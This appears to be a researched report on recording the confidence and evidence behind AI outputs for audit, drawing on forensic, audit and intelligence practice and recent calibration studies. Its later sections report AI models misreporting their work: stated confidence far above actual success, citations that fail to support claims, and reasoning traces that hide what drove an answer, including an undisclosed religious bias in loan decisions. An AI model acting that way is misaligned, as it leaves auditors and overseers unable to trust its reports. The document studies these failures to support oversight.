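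In the English murder case *R v T*, for example, marks at the scene resembled the soles of the defendant's trainers. In his notes, the examiner estimated that one shoe in five had that pattern, one in ten was about the right size and half had similar wear. If the defendant's trainers made the marks, he would expect to see all three features. Assuming that the features were independent, the likelihood ratio was therefore 1 / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 100.

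A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds that the trainers made the marks by 100. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability is now about 99%. If they were 1 to 1,000, they are now 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Scientists therefore report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which has heard the other evidence.

Many reports replace the number with a phrase, and the phrases vary. The table compares a scale that UK forensic providers published in 2009 with one that a US working group recommended for DNA in 2018.

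| Likelihood ratio | UK scale | US DNA scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Moderate support | Limited support |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Moderate support |
| 50,000 | Very strong support | Strong support |

In *R v T*, the examiner's report gave his conclusion only as "moderate" support and left out the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2010. It objected that the figures for how common such shoes were had no firm statistical basis, and that the report had not disclosed how the examiner reached his conclusion. Many forensic scientists thought the court was wrong to restrict likelihood ratios, but the complaint about disclosure is hard to dispute, because the defence could not challenge the one-in-five estimate without knowing the examiner had used it.

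A face recognition match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves far more doubt if the police found the person by searching a million photographs than if a witness had already named them. An auditor therefore needs to know how the person came to be compared, as well as the strength of the match. The AI Act's requirement to log the reference database partly meets this need.

### Financial auditing

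Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1215*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's documentation standard. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard's central test is whether "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" could understand from the records the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. That person must also be able to find out who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

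The standard does not ask for a probability that the accounts are right. Instead, it has several rules that make it harder to present a weak conclusion as a strong one:

- Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions.
- They must document disagreements within the team and how they resolved them.
- They should write more where the work involved more judgement, as accounting estimates do.
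- After they close the file, they can add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

Auditors must generally keep the audit file for seven years. They now have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the file, down from 45, according to the Federal Register (2024). If the file is later found not to show a piece of work, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that the work was done. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough alone.

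Applicant B's log entry would fail a similar test, because an experienced lender from another bank could not tell from it where the €2,450 came from. If the bank also held account statements showing salary payments of €2,900 a month, the rule on contradictory evidence in a lending version of *AS 1215* would require it to keep a record of the discrepancy with the refusal, even if the scoring system had ignored it.

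Audit files are clearly useful, because inspectors use them to judge the quality of the work. It is harder to show that keeping them makes audits more accurate. An audit's accuracy is harder to check than a forecast's, because the true state of a company's accounts may never become known.

### What happened when analysts recorded numbers

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions gave a number out of ten beside most forecasts, such as "very unlikely [1/10]". The versions sent to readers omitted the numbers.

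The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts (those without an "if"), but 372 had no number because their wording, such as "could" or "might", was too vague. Two outside experts then determined what had happened, but the outcome was ambiguous in another 381 cases, usually because the forecast was imprecise. After some smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

Mandel and Barnes scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

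B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074, whereas someone who gave the overall frequency of events as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. The difference has two parts. The analysts gained 0.182 by separating events that happened from events that did not, and lost 0.016 through poor calibration:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The calibration loss corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Most of the gap came from underconfidence, because events that the analysts considered likely happened more often than they had said. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, and so on, would have cut the gap to under 5 points. But they tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, and turning 90% into certainty is dangerous for an intelligence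 agency. They warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the results showed that analysts in general are well calibrated. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half had nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The experts also rated the questions' difficulty after learning the outcomes. The Brier score penalizes a missed war no more than a false alarm.

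The original researchers answered part of this in a follow-up. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words they could translate into numbers. They again found very good calibration and some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success. An independent replication in another country's agency would be more persuasive, but Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

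The two Canadian studies show that writing down probabilities made analysts' forecasts measurable, and that a probability is of little use to an auditor if the statement it belongs to is vague. Someone can later mark "The borrower will default within 12 months" right or wrong, but not "The borrower may struggle." The studies can't show that writing down probabilities improved anyone's forecasts, because they had no comparison group of analysts who recorded nothing.

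The good results also do not seem to extend to snap judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed over 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. The test measured intuition, whereas the Canadian analysts had time to think, and colleagues and managers who could question them. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so at least some of this overconfidence seems correctable.

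### How readers interpret the words

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the report meant about a 30% chance, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed.

Publishing a scale does not fully solve this problem. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203 and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Without a guide, their answers matched the official bands only 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets right after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% matched. Putting the full table one click away helped little. Since a third of answers fell outside the bands even with the numbers in the text, an auditor should not assume that the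 person who acted on a stated confidence understood it.

Auditors could also misread phrases that express confidence. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had analysts read intelligence reports and assign numbers to the likelihoods the reports implied. A later commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these numbers correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so the readers may have been partly scoring their own opinions. An AI system that produces a number should therefore store it, even if it shows the user only a phrase.

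### What carries over to machines

Several of these practices would work for an AI system with little change. A log could have separate fields for the likelihood of an output and the quality of its evidence, like the two sentences in an intelligence report. It could keep contradictory inputs, and the bank could test a sample of entries by asking an experienced outsider to follow them. Recalibration may even be easier than it is for people, since a developer can apply a correction to every output at once. (Whether an AI system's stated confidence deserves to be recorded at all is the subject of the next section.)

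Accountability is harder to carry over to AI. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts did well partly because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers. A forensic scientist can face cross-examination, and an auditor can lose the right to practise. A language model that reads payslips faces no such consequences. Someone at the bank can be held accountable for using it, as intelligence staff are under Directive 505, but that person may not know why it produced €2,450. Asking the model afterwards would produce a new output, which may not describe how it arrived at the first one.

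The bank can run the payslip reader on the same payslip a thousand times without earlier answers influencing later ones, which is impossible with an analyst. If the bank kept the payslip, the settings and the exact version of the model, it could see how much the inferred income varied. It could also hide the income on 10,000 complete payslips and measure how far the inferred figures were from the true ones, without waiting years for outcomes as the Canadian study did. These tests might show that the reader is usually accurate, but someone would still have to call the employer to find out whether it was accurate for Applicant B.

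## Can an AI system's stated confidence be trusted enough to record?

Scores from models that choose among fixed options, and error ranges based on cases with known answers, are often accurate enough to record as probabilities if someone has tested them on similar cases. The confidence a language model states in words is usually too high, by about 50 percentage points in one recent experiment. But it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it is still worth recording to rank outputs, for example to decide which ones a person should check first.

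### Where the numbers come from

A *classifier* chooses among fixed options, such as "default" and "repay", and gives each one a score. A typical credit model built from decision trees adds up the trees' outputs to get a total z, then converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −0.8 gives 0.31, an estimate of how often people with these inputs default. The estimate treats every input as correct, including Applicant B's guessed income.

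A language model writes its answer in pieces, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the answer's *word probability*, the chance of producing that exact wording. If the payslip reader writes an income in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the word probability is 0.43. Answers with the same meaning, such as "€2,450" and "2450 euros", split the probability between them, so a low figure may only mean that there were several ways to write the answer.

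The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. That number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a rival kind of model, objects that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. That is a fair warning, but the number is not just an imitation of how people talk. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that language models compute a confidence signal while they write an answer and retrieve it when asked.

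Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask about ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the *semantic entropy* is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

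Suppose the payslip reader processes Applicant B's payslip ten times and gives €2,450 seven times, €2,600 twice and €2,300 once. The entropy of these answers is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

Farquhar's team tested this on language models from 2023. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. But repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If the reader fills the gap with a typical income for the applicant's job, it may give the same guess, €2,450, ten times out of ten.

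### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* builds a range from the errors that a system made on cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out a simple version, which would work like this for the payslip reader:

1. The bank takes 999 complete payslips that it did not use to develop the reader, and hides the income on each.
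2. The reader infers the incomes, and the bank calculates how far each one is from the truth.
3. The bank sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage it takes the 900th, because the rule is to take 90% of one more than the number of payslips. Suppose this error is €900.
4. For each new payslip, the range is the inferred income plus or minus €900. For Applicant B, that is €1,550 to €3,350.

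If X is the input, Y the true answer, C(X) the range and α the error rate the bank will accept, the guarantee is

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This is true however bad the reader is, because a worse reader gets wider ranges. The main assumption is that new cases come from the same population as the test cases. Applicant B may not fit that assumption, because people who send incomplete payslips may have more irregular pay than people who send complete ones.

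The bank could use this income range to calculate a range of default probabilities for the loan decision. If its credit model gives Applicant B a default probability of 0.58 at an income of €1,550 and 0.12 at €3,350, and the probability falls steadily in between, the range is 0.12 to 0.58.

The guarantee is an average over everyone who might apply. Suppose 90% of applicants have steady jobs, and their ranges contain the true income 97% of the time. The other 10% do seasonal work, and their ranges contain it only 27% of the time. Overall coverage is

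0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90

The bank's ranges meet its 90% promise but are nearly useless for seasonal workers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical version, in which a doctor's predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

No method can fully solve this without further assumptions. If the inputs are continuous, no earlier case is exactly like the new one, so we can't use the data to rule out that the new one behaves differently. Barber and colleagues explain that guaranteeing 95% coverage for every exact set of inputs would require infinitely wide ranges almost everywhere. They prove that even guaranteeing it for every possible group making up at least 10% of the population would require ranges about as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage across the population as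 a whole.

A bank that names the groups in advance can do better with methods like those in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). It could then promise 90% coverage for seasonal workers in particular, though it would need enough of their payslips to keep the ranges reasonably narrow.

Conformal prediction is less useful for predicting the default itself, where it produces a set that could contain "repay", "default" or both. For someone with a 31% chance of defaulting, "repay" alone would be wrong 31% of the time, so a set that is 90% reliable for that person would have to contain both, which would give a loan officer no information.

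### How to measure calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove right. It sorts N outputs into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in mathematics. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

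| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 ≈ 0.513

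The stated probabilities were therefore about 51 percentage points too high on average.

The *Brier score*, the squared-error measure from the study of Canadian intelligence forecasts, works for AI systems too, and lower is again better. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% can expect to score

¼ × (0.25 − 1)² + ¾ × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

For the mathematics problems, the model scored 0.351. It would have done better by stating 50% every time, which always gives 0.25.

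Researchers often measure how well confidence ranks outputs using *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The mathematics model scored 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or above, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use its confidence scores to choose which problems to start with, but anyone who read "0.8" as an 80% chance of success would greatly overestimate its chance of being right.

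Measured calibration error also depends on the number of outputs tested. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses artificial cases with known true probabilities, including a credit-risk task. Even the true probabilities showed some calibration error when checked across groups, because outcomes vary by chance. If 50 people each have exactly a 31% risk of default, the share who default will typically differ from 31% by about 5 percentage points.

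### What recent experiments found

Some of the best results are for classifiers. *GLiDE* (2026) presents a model that chooses among given options and has an expected calibration error of 0.02. Of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, 97.4% were right.

Other classifiers do much worse. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared Jev, a similar model, with 19 language models on 15 text-labelling tasks. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157, better than that of the stated confidence of 16 language models but worse than that of Claude Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). On one task, labelling empathy, Jev's ECE was 0.538, so a model with a good median can still give useless confidence figures on a particular task.

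The reliability of stated confidence also varies widely between language models on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The best Brier score (lower is better) was 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, which would score 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, even though it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

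Three other experiments, with the mathematics one, allow a simple comparison of average confidence with the share of successes:

- Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, after publishing their plan for the analysis.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering by agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. The table uses only answers with at least 90% confidence, which were nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.
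- Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent running the same model then reviewed each finished piece of work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Task | Model | Average confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six question sets | 11 models from 2024 and 2025 | 88% | 79% |
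| Question answering by agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 83% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Unsolved mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Difficulty explains much of this pattern. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. On average, the models gave a 34% chance that their guess was within one year, but the true chance was just under 10%.

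In the same test, however, the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Some language models can therefore state probabilities well when the task is a familiar kind of estimate.

Developers can also correct overconfidence afterwards. *Platt scaling* fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rates seen in past cases. Kaddour and colleagues found that it cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected figures would mostly be close to the average success rate of 35%. They would be well calibrated but would do little to help find the failures.

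Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs may make it better at separating good work from bad. This instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

### Why language models make confident errors

Overconfidence may come partly from how developers train models. In 2023, OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, but less so after further training with reinforcement learning.

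Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models hallucinate because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who select models by their test scores will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know", and the other may give some.

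The proposed remedy is to tell the model the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs three points. Answering is worth 0.2 points on average to a model that is right 80% of the time, but costs 0.6 points if it is right only 60% of the time.

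Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. When each wrong answer was penalized three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The instructions explained the scoring, so the models were not guessing just because wrong answers carried no penalty.

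This argument explains confident answers better than it explains high confidence figures. A model loses no marks on an ordinary test for writing "40% sure" beside a guess. Developers can also train the figure directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded models according to the Brier score of their stated confidence. A model gets the best expected Brier score by giving its true chance of being right.

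### Hidden probabilities, long tasks and changing conditions

Many commercial AI services do not reveal word probabilities. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) could study them only in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had five of these models answer difficult questions from three tests using web searches, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The figure from the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat the word-probability measures for every model on every test. A user of a large commercial model may therefore lose little by not having word probabilities.

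Word probabilities matter more for small language models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also reports that word probabilities are much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Many models of that size are open-weight, so a bank that runs one itself can record the probabilities.

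Checking agreement between answers doesn't require word probabilities, but it takes several times the computation. Li and colleagues tried it with two models and eight attempts per question. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, did worse than stated confidence on web-research questions but better on expert-level exam questions.

Stated confidence is harder to trust on long tasks, because an agent can be confident in each step and still be likely to get the result wrong. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is 36%. Real agents don't follow this formula, since they can correct their mistakes or compound them. Li and colleagues found that agents changed direction in 87% of attempts on one web-research test, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons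 is little evidence about the final answer. Halfway through an attempt, no measure they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate confidence from an agent's whole sequence of steps and report better calibration than standard methods on eight tests. This method requires a record of the steps, so a confidence estimate at the end of a long task may depend on good logs of the earlier steps.

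Finally, calibration can fail when conditions change. Farquhar and colleagues tested a detector trained on labelled examples to spot wrong answers, and it did worse on questions from a different dataset. Conformal ranges have the same weakness. If a new payslip layout doubled the reader's errors, the bank would keep recording plus or minus €900 until it tested the reader again. Updating the language model could have the same effect.

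### Which figures are worth recording

Every one of these figures is worth recording for some tasks, but only some of them as probabilities.

| Figure | Record it as | Suitable tasks | Information to keep with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | A probability, if recent tests support it | Frequent decisions with outcomes that someone can check | Model version, test date, results for important groups |
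| Word probability | A ranking | Short answers from small language models | Exact answer, model version, settings |
| Stated confidence | A ranking, unless tests on the same task show good calibration | Short questions and finished long tasks | Wording of the request, meaning of "success", original and corrected figures |
| Agreement among answers | A ranking | Factual questions and reading documents | Number of attempts, the answers, how the system grouped them |
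| Conformal range | A range with a stated average coverage | Amounts with known answers for similar cases | Coverage, test cases used, results for important groups |

A poorly calibrated confidence figure can still be worth storing, because developers need the original figures to work out a correction. The record should mark it as uncorrected so that nobody mistakes it for a probability. It is harder to justify storing an agent's confidence halfway through a long task as a forecast, although it may help an engineer find where the task went wrong.

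For Applicant B, the bank could record 0.31 as a probability if its credit model had passed recent tests on loans the bank had granted. It could also record the income range of €1,550 to €3,350, with a note that the test payslips were complete and Applicant B's was not. If the reader gave a confidence of 95% for the €2,450, the bank could use the 95% to decide which payslips to check first, but not to justify skipping the call to the employer.

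## Can the evidence behind an output be recorded?

The software around an AI system can log exactly which documents and data the system received, and anyone with those documents can check whether they support what the system wrote. Establishing which of them caused the output is much harder. In recent tests, leading models' citations often failed to support the claims beside them, and models' written reasoning often omitted information that had changed the answer. Marking each input as verified, unverified or inferred may therefore be more useful to an auditor than keeping all of the written reasoning.

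### Available, cited and causal evidence

Suppose the legible part of Applicant B's payslip shows the job title "warehouse supervisor" and a tax deduction, but not the monthly total. The payslip reader looks up the job in a wage table, which gives typical pay of €2,450 a month. It then reports €2,450 as the applicant's income and cites the payslip.

The reader had two sources and cited one. To find out what caused the figure, the bank could change only the wage table's entry, to €2,800, and run the reader ten more times. If it reports €2,800 in nine of the ten runs, the wage table probably caused the original answer and the citation was misleading.

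That conclusion is only an estimate, and the true share over many runs could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The result can also depend on how the bank does the test. If the tax deduction also implied about €2,450, the reader might give the same answer with either the wage table or the tax deduction removed, so removing one source at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If the supplier has updated the model since the refusal, the bank would be testing a different reader.

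### Logs of documents and tool calls

A *tool call* is a request from an AI system to another program, such as a database or search engine. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the record of a tool call must include the tool, its input format, the values sent to it, the result and the later steps that received the result. For Applicant B, the record would show that the reader sent "warehouse supervisor" to the wage table, got back €2,450 and passed that figure to the scoring system.

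Separate software can write this record, so the model does not have to. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant whose logging software adds a line to a log for every action the AI takes and never changes earlier lines. The software also stores a fingerprint of each file, calculated with a standard method called SHA-256. The fingerprint changes if even one character of the file does, so a match shows that an auditor has the same file the AI used.

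*AuditWeave* (2026) separates provenance, meaning which sources and steps led to a conclusion, from integrity, meaning whether anyone altered the record afterwards. It protects integrity with a *hash chain*, in which the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the fingerprint function and h_i is the fingerprint of entry i. If someone later changes the source of Applicant B's income from "wage table" to "payslip", that entry's stored fingerprint will no longer match it.

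However, a bank that runs its own log could recalculate the whole chain after changing an entry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) accepts that such a log still requires trust in its operator, and proposes storing fingerprints on a blockchain. Emailing the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening would give much the same protection.

A fingerprint can't restore a lost document, so the bank would have to keep the payslip and the version of the wage table that the reader consulted. The log also can't show that the reader used everything it received, or that any of it was true, since even a forged payslip gets a valid fingerprint. But the log would still expose the guess about Applicant B's income, because it would contain the wage-table lookup.

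### Citations for single claims

A citation is most useful to an auditor when it links one claim to one passage. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a "receipt" that makes this link by recording the document's fingerprint, the passage's position and a quotation from it. Software can check that the quotation appears at that position. A receipt linking €2,450 to Applicant B's payslip would fail because the payslip doesn't contain that figure.

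Deciding whether a real passage supports a claim takes judgement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in answer to research questions. The researchers then retrieved each cited page, checked whether the link worked, and used an AI judge to decide whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for six of the models.

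| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Letting models search more made their citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, the pages it cited supported 79% of its cited claims, but with up to 150 calls the share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. A long list of consulted sources is therefore weak evidence that a report is well founded.

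The test was harsh. It counted a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and the judge treated uncertain cases as unsupported. Other tests have produced better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models may do better still. A bank can't assume that any of these rates apply to its own system, and it shouldn't take a working link to a relevant page as a sign that the claim is right.

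A cited source may support a claim without having been used to produce it, because some systems write the text first and look for sources afterwards. If Applicant B really did earn €2,450 and later sent in a complete payslip, the reader could correctly cite the payslip for a figure it had taken from the wage table.

### Feature attribution

The bank's credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and always gives the same score for the same inputs, so the bank can find out exactly what score a different income would have produced. *Feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the score. The best-known method uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory.

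*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the method to refused loans. It starts with an approved reference applicant, replaces their details with the refused applicant's one group at a time, and averages each group's effect over every possible order. Suppose Applicant B differs from the reference applicant only in income and credit history.

| Income | Credit history | Estimated default probability |
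|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.19 |
| Applicant B's | Reference applicant's | 0.27 |
| Reference applicant's | Applicant B's | 0.21 |
| Applicant B's | Applicant B's | 0.31 |

If income changes first, it adds 0.08 and credit history then adds 0.04. If credit history changes first, it adds 0.02 and income then adds 0.10. On average, income adds 0.09 and credit history 0.03, which together make up the whole gap of 0.12.

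The sum is exact, but only for this reference applicant. If the reference applicant had also earned €2,450 and passed because of an excellent credit history, Applicant B's income would contribute nothing. Swapping details can also create implausible applicants, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous mortgage, and the method doesn't check for them.

Researchers also have no agreed test of whether an explanation matches what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, *sufficiency*, keeps only the factors an explanation names and rates the explanation higher if the model's score barely changes. Another, *comprehensiveness*, removes those factors and rates the explanation higher if the model's score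 changes a lot.

Suppose a model's score for refusing an applicant is 0.9, and two explanations each name one factor.

| Factor named | Score with only this factor | Score without this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Large loan | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Low income does better on sufficiency, because it keeps the score at 0.6 on its own. The large loan does better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for low income. This can happen if a large loan matters mainly in combination with another factor, such as a short credit history.

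Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. They examined one US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters and found that the legal setting supported some of the method's choices but left others open. A recorded attribution score therefore means little unless the record also identifies the method and the reference applicants.

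Like the ensemble of credit models described earlier, attribution would not reveal the guess about Applicant B's income, because it works only from the €2,450 that the credit model received.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, appears well suited to recording what an output rested on. To test whether it is, researchers add a hint or another detail to a question, then check whether the trace mentions the addition in cases where it changed the answer.

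*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates depend partly on how the traces are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

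A model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of invented loan applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. When the decision changed between versions, only 12% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said in the other that good credit outweighed them. An auditor who read either trace alone would have found an ordinary lending reason. The researchers detected the influence of religion by changing the input and running the model again.

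Traces seem especially weak at recording the use of information that arrives through a tool, as a payslip or wage table often would. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, such statements were less common when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

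They also tried telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. The difference between the two routes, measured by how often answers followed a preference without the trace recording it, shrank for seven models but grew for four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the traces became worse at recording clues from the user's message. (The experiment tested preferences rather than facts such as income, and its standard was stricter than asking whether the trace mentioned the clue at all.)

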